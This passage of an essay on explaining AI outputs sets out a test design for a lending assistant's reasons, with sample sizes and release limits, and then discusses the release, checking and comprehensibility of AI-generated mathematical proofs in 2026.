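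**How many.** Suppose underwriters follow half of the wrong recommendations without reasons, and the company hopes to cut that to 35%. The usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, is:

decisions needed per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.35, this comes to about 166 decisions on planted errors in each group. But an underwriter who accepts one error is more likely to accept others, so eight decisions by one person provide less information than eight by different people. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, to about 400. At eight errors per person, the company needs 50 underwriters in each group, or 150 in all. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

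A small company may not be able to recruit 150 underwriters, but it can use fewer if each one judges some files with reasons and some without, in random order. This cancels out much of the difference between careful and careless people.

**What stops the release.** The company writes down its limits before the test, because afterwards almost any result can look acceptable.

| Measure | Stop the release if |
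|---|---|
| Meaning of the "8 in 10" line | Fewer than 9 in 10 underwriters can say what it refers to |
| Predicting the assistant | Underwriters with reasons are no better than those without at guessing whether a changed payslip would change the recommendation |
| Following wrong recommendations | The results can't rule out that reasons increase this by more than 10 points |
| Any one kind of planted error | More than half of the underwriters miss it |
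| Final decisions | They are less accurate than those of underwriters working alone |

The limit on wrong recommendations puts the burden of proof on the company. With 50 people per group, the margin of error is about 11 points. Reasons that really cut overreliance by 15 points would almost certainly pass, while useless ones would fail about half the time. Testing only ten people wouldn't help the company, because a test that small can't rule anything out.

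The company should recalculate the accuracy of the final decisions with the formula above, using the assistant's real error rate instead of the planted 20%. It should also assume that the test makes the product look better than it is, because underwriters who see an error in every fifth file stay more alert than those who see one a month. Airports deal with this problem by occasionally adding images of fake weapons to baggage scans. A bank could similarly add old files with known errors to the normal queue, as long as no decision on them reaches a customer.

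The applicant's letter needs its own test on people who might apply for a loan, including some who read with difficulty. Participants read a refusal letter, then say what counted against them, what they could change and whom to call. One version should contain a mistake that they can find by comparing the letter with a payslip. If 45 of 50 people answer correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so a company that promises "nine in ten" needs a larger sample. A company that tests online also has to watch for people who paste the letter into a chatbot. *Improving LLM Interpretability* excluded 36 participants for repeatedly copying text.

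An assessor should ask for the dated test plan, the files and the four counts behind any claim about reliance. The counts are how often people followed right recommendations and wrong ones, with and without the explanation. After a model update, the company should repeat at least the part of the test with planted errors.

If the reasons don't improve underwriters' decisions, the company can release the assistant with only the recommendation and its tested reliability, provided this simpler version meets the other limits. The bank still has to give applicants true reasons for a refusal, even if those reasons didn't help its underwriters.

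## When nobody yet understands the output: AI-written proofs

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody knows why it works, whereas a bank may wait years to learn whether it was right to make a loan and rarely learns whether it was right to refuse one. By autumn 2026, AI was producing computer-checkable proofs faster than anyone could read them, and mathematicians had to work out what a developer owes them when its output is correct but nobody understands it.

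### What the mathematicians asked for

On 21 September 2026, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI announced that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It gave few details, and nobody outside the company could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

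OpenAI approached some leading mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the nine members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

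The group asked mathematicians how labs should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). They start from the traditional rule that the authors of a paper understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants that person to follow the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. A lab that releases results nobody understands must ensure that understanding follows. AGMAI asks such a lab to:

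1. rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements
2. search the literature and credit whoever first had the ideas, even if the model found them independently
3. deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls and that records later changes
4. publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
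5. formalise the proofs as far as possible, which means writing them in a language a computer can check, and state what remains unchecked
6. explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
7. help pay for the work of understanding, in proportion to how important and complex the results are

The argument for the first two steps is the same as the argument for labelling a credit score once, so that every bank doesn't have to ask what it means. A lab can have its own model tidy a paper before release, so that every reader doesn't have to decipher it. AGMAI accepts that models may not write as well as mathematicians, but says labs must still do their best.

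The money comes on condition that labs do not direct the work of understanding the proofs. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide which efforts get funding, and rules itself out. The condition makes sense because a company that chose which of its results to have explained could favour those that make its model look good. Langenbucher and Bauer want a neutral body to explain credit scores for much the same reason.

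AGMAI also made a more basic request, which was that labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use.

### What OpenAI released

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), published on 10 October, gives the most detailed early count of what OpenAI supplied.

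| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Readable papers | Promised better exposition in future releases |
| Credit to earlier work | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Independent repository | Used its own GitHub repository, with a log of changes, while looking for a community-hosted one |
| Prompts, reasoning and cost | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
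| Formal proofs | Supplied complete ones for about 42% |
| Failures | Reported about 4,000 problems tried |
| Funding | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |
| No tests on closed models | Declined |

The failure count is the most informative disclosure. The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. That rate is still remarkably high for open research problems, but Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. A success rate depends heavily on which problems the company counts, so AGMAI was right to ask how labs choose them.

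The missing prompts are harder to excuse, because publishing a few hundred of them would have taken little work. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

The share of results with formal proofs depends on whether one counts problems or manuscripts. DeMillo and Lipton, two computer scientists who strongly oppose the release, put the number of computer-checked papers at 162. That is 44% of the 372 problems but only 22% of the 722 manuscripts, so the figure of 42% apparently counts problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

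On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, the company had also repaired 14 others. Leech and his co-authors consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics, and 17 out of 722 is a small share. But few people can have read much of the collection in four days. The results also depend on one another. For example, the 62-page solution of a famous problem about equations with fractional solutions uses two other new results from the same release.

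The company had done better with a smaller batch. In August it published ten results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, and every argument had a formal proof. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. Solving problems has become cheap, but preparing the solutions for readers still takes people's time. If a specialist needed one month to understand each of the 372 results in the October release, the work would take 31 years.

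OpenAI says it continues to test closed models because this speeds up the development of tools that scientists will eventually use. That explains why it ran the model on 4,000 problems, but not why it published the papers before improving them. A better defence is that AGMAI had also asked for results "as soon as possible", and rewriting 722 papers properly in a week would have been difficult. But the company could have released the formally checked results first and the others as they became ready.

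### What a computer check leaves open

The usual tool for checking proofs is Lean, the program that verified the theorem about unstable rankings. A Lean file contains a statement, the definitions it relies on and the proof. A small core program checks that every step follows from earlier ones, but it can't check whether the statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

Suppose a model has to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, but its Lean file has "by at most 2" instead. The pair 7 and 7 now counts, because the difference is zero. Since there are infinitely many primes, a few lines are enough to prove the new statement. Lean would rightly accept that proof, but it wouldn't answer the original question.

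DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give a historical example. In the 18th century, Euler showed that a solid with flat faces satisfies this formula:

vertices − edges + faces = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so Euler's formula (vertices minus edges plus faces) gives 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had in mind solids without holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed another century to define them properly. DeMillo and Lipton argue that the October release left mathematicians with the same kind of work, since they had to spend days finding out whether the model's answer addressed the intended question before they could assess it.

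That complaint is fair for a complicated statement but weaker for a short one built from standard definitions. One of OpenAI's main results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how evenly the primes are spread. The proof takes 199 pages, but its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's shared library. An expert can check those nine lines without reading the proof.

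In the most famous case, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code, which would fill 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its library certified the next day that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

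The checker can fail too. DeMillo and Lipton describe bugs that people and AI agents found in Lean in the summer of 2026. Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and an independent checker called Nanoda also missed the mistake. They conclude that formal proof merely replaces trust in people with trust in software. This understates the benefit, because once programmers have repaired a checker, anyone can run every old proof through it again, whereas human referees can't reread the whole literature. But the bugs are a good reason to use more than one checker, especially for results that many other proofs will build on.

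### Whether a proof is any use before people understand it

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, criticise it, simplify it, and use its ideas on other problems. In their new paper, DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the October release. A machine can now write proofs at almost no cost, but people still have limited time to read them. DeMillo and Lipton hold that whoever produced a result bears the full burden of showing that it matters. They think a lab should pick one important theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer questions.

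Their test is good, and it is stricter than anything AGMAI requires, because a person must understand the proof before the lab asks others to spend time on it. They go too far when they claim that a proof nobody can read has practically no value. Mathematicians often prove results of the form "if A is true, so is B". A proof of A then makes B certain, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. The zeta function result had this effect on many earlier theorems, and four other papers in the release cite it.

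The strongest supporters of the release value it as a huge addition to what mathematicians know. András Juhász of Oxford makes a related case in *AI and Mathematics* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians. Some of his colleagues want to keep AI away from certain problems so that people can work on them slowly. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but refused because they valued the experience of running experiments. He thinks mathematics should increase public knowledge and understanding, and that researchers' enjoyment of the process is no reason to withhold a discovery.

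The comparison is effective against a ban but less so against AGMAI, because a mathematician can't apply a technique she can't follow, whereas a patient can take a drug that no one understands. Juhász seems to accept this, since his argument relies on the AI producing a "checkable, human-readable proof" that others can study and generalise.

Hadari and Koberda distinguish "knowledge", meaning results together with the arguments and evidence that support them, from "understanding", meaning a grasp of how the ideas fit together. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis gave mathematicians good public grounds for accepting the theorem, but they still had to find out why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

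A well-written paper used to be evidence that its author understood the proof. Hadari and Koberda note that many of OpenAI's manuscripts contain sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections, so they aren't the uniformly unreadable mass that DeMillo and Lipton describe. But a good explanation in the text no longer shows that anyone at OpenAI understood the proof, just as a fluent refusal letter doesn't show a customer that anyone at the bank understood the decision.

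How long understanding takes will depend on the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a member of AGMAI, thinks the machines' proofs are badly written but not unreadable. It also reports that the mathematician Scott Armstrong expects people to understand OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow within weeks, so understanding will simply come after the proof instead of before it. One group of researchers used Claude and ChatGPT mainly to work out what OpenAI's paper was stating. They then checked their reading against the paper, and Armstrong and Tuomo Kuusi compared it with the Lean code for them. Gowers worries more that the institutions through which mathematicians digest new work will disappear before anything adequate replaces them.

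### What could make a proof easier to follow

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand computer programs, suggests a partial measure. His software looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each one with a short reference to a shared library. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he proposes doing the same with proofs and treating length as a rough guide to how comprehensible they are:

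total length = new definitions and lemmas + the proof that uses them

A lemma is a smaller result that a longer proof relies on. Suppose a machine's proof repeats the same 40-line argument 25 times, for a total of 1,000 lines. If the lab states the argument once as a lemma and refers to it in one line each time, the total drops to 65 lines. Anything already in the shared library doesn't count toward the total, since readers are supposed to know it.

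A lab could do this before release, and an assessor could measure the result. Length is only a guide, though, as Letovsky accepts, and the library has to match the reader. A student may have to read 30 other papers to follow a proof that is short for a specialist, so even mathematicians may need layers.

Some evidence suggests that AI proofs follow their own pattern. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cited for propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proofs, and the AI was more likely to diverge from people on propositions with more complex proofs. The comparison doesn't measure how hard the proofs are to read, but it suggests that AI proofs will be least familiar to mathematicians where they most need help.

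### Putting the burden on whoever submits

Academic institutions can't force a lab to explain its results, but they can set conditions for accepting papers. For example, a conference could require every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

The rule would leave the work of explaining to the people who want attention for their results, and they would have more of it to do with each paper they submit. The video would also give reviewers something to judge. But an author could read out a script that a language model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a video to ask why a step works. A live talk, as DeMillo and Lipton propose, would be a better test but would take much more time. With 1,500 submissions, ten-minute videos alone would take 250 hours to watch.

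Some proposals also make individual authors responsible. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, presented by the London Mathematical Society, asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and ensure their results are correct. Boldt (2026) goes further in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, holding that human authors must come up with intuitive explanations when an AI's results are hard to understand.

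Such rules work when someone wants a publication or a job. OpenAI could post its 722 manuscripts itself, so it didn't need a conference or journal to accept them. AGMAI's recommendations are aimed at that situation, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI followed them only in part.

Mathematicians also need a reason to explain AI-written proofs. If universities mainly reward new theorems, a young researcher who spends a year making sense of a machine's proof may damage her career. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends changing academic incentives as the relative value of different kinds of work changes. It also recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding how the shared libraries are built.

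### Why a bank or a clinic can't wait

The Riemann hypothesis proof came with excellent evidence that it was correct, but others had to do the work of understanding it. In the phone contract case, CK's first explanation was readable but apparently described the wrong calculation. A developer can evidently supply evidence that an output is right without an explanation people can use, or the explanation without the evidence, so an assessor should ask for each separately.

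A lender can't get evidence as strong as a Lean proof check for a single decision. "This applicant will default within two years" is a prediction, and logic alone can't prove it. The best available evidence is a record of how often similar predictions came true. A bank that calls its model "verified" may mean only that the software runs as designed. Diagnoses fall between the two, because an eye specialist can examine the patient and check the screening tool's result.

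Mathematicians can also agree on the definitions in advance, while the facts in a loan application may be wrong. If the lending assistant treats a month of unpaid leave as a pay cut, its recommendation can be unfair even if its calculation is flawless. The applicant may be the only person who knows about the leave, and she can correct the mistake only if the bank tells her that April's payslip counted against her. The bank can't wait until it has checked the output to give her an explanation, because her response is part of the check.

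Patients also need some kinds of explanation sooner than others. A clinic can reasonably use a well-tested screening tool before scientists fully understand how it recognises disease, but the patient needs a basic explanation in plain language straight away.

Understanding a theorem can wait for years, and experts will eventually want to study it if it is important enough. But no experts will study one woman's refused mortgage, so if the bank and the developer can't explain the decision when she receives it, she will probably never find out what went wrong.
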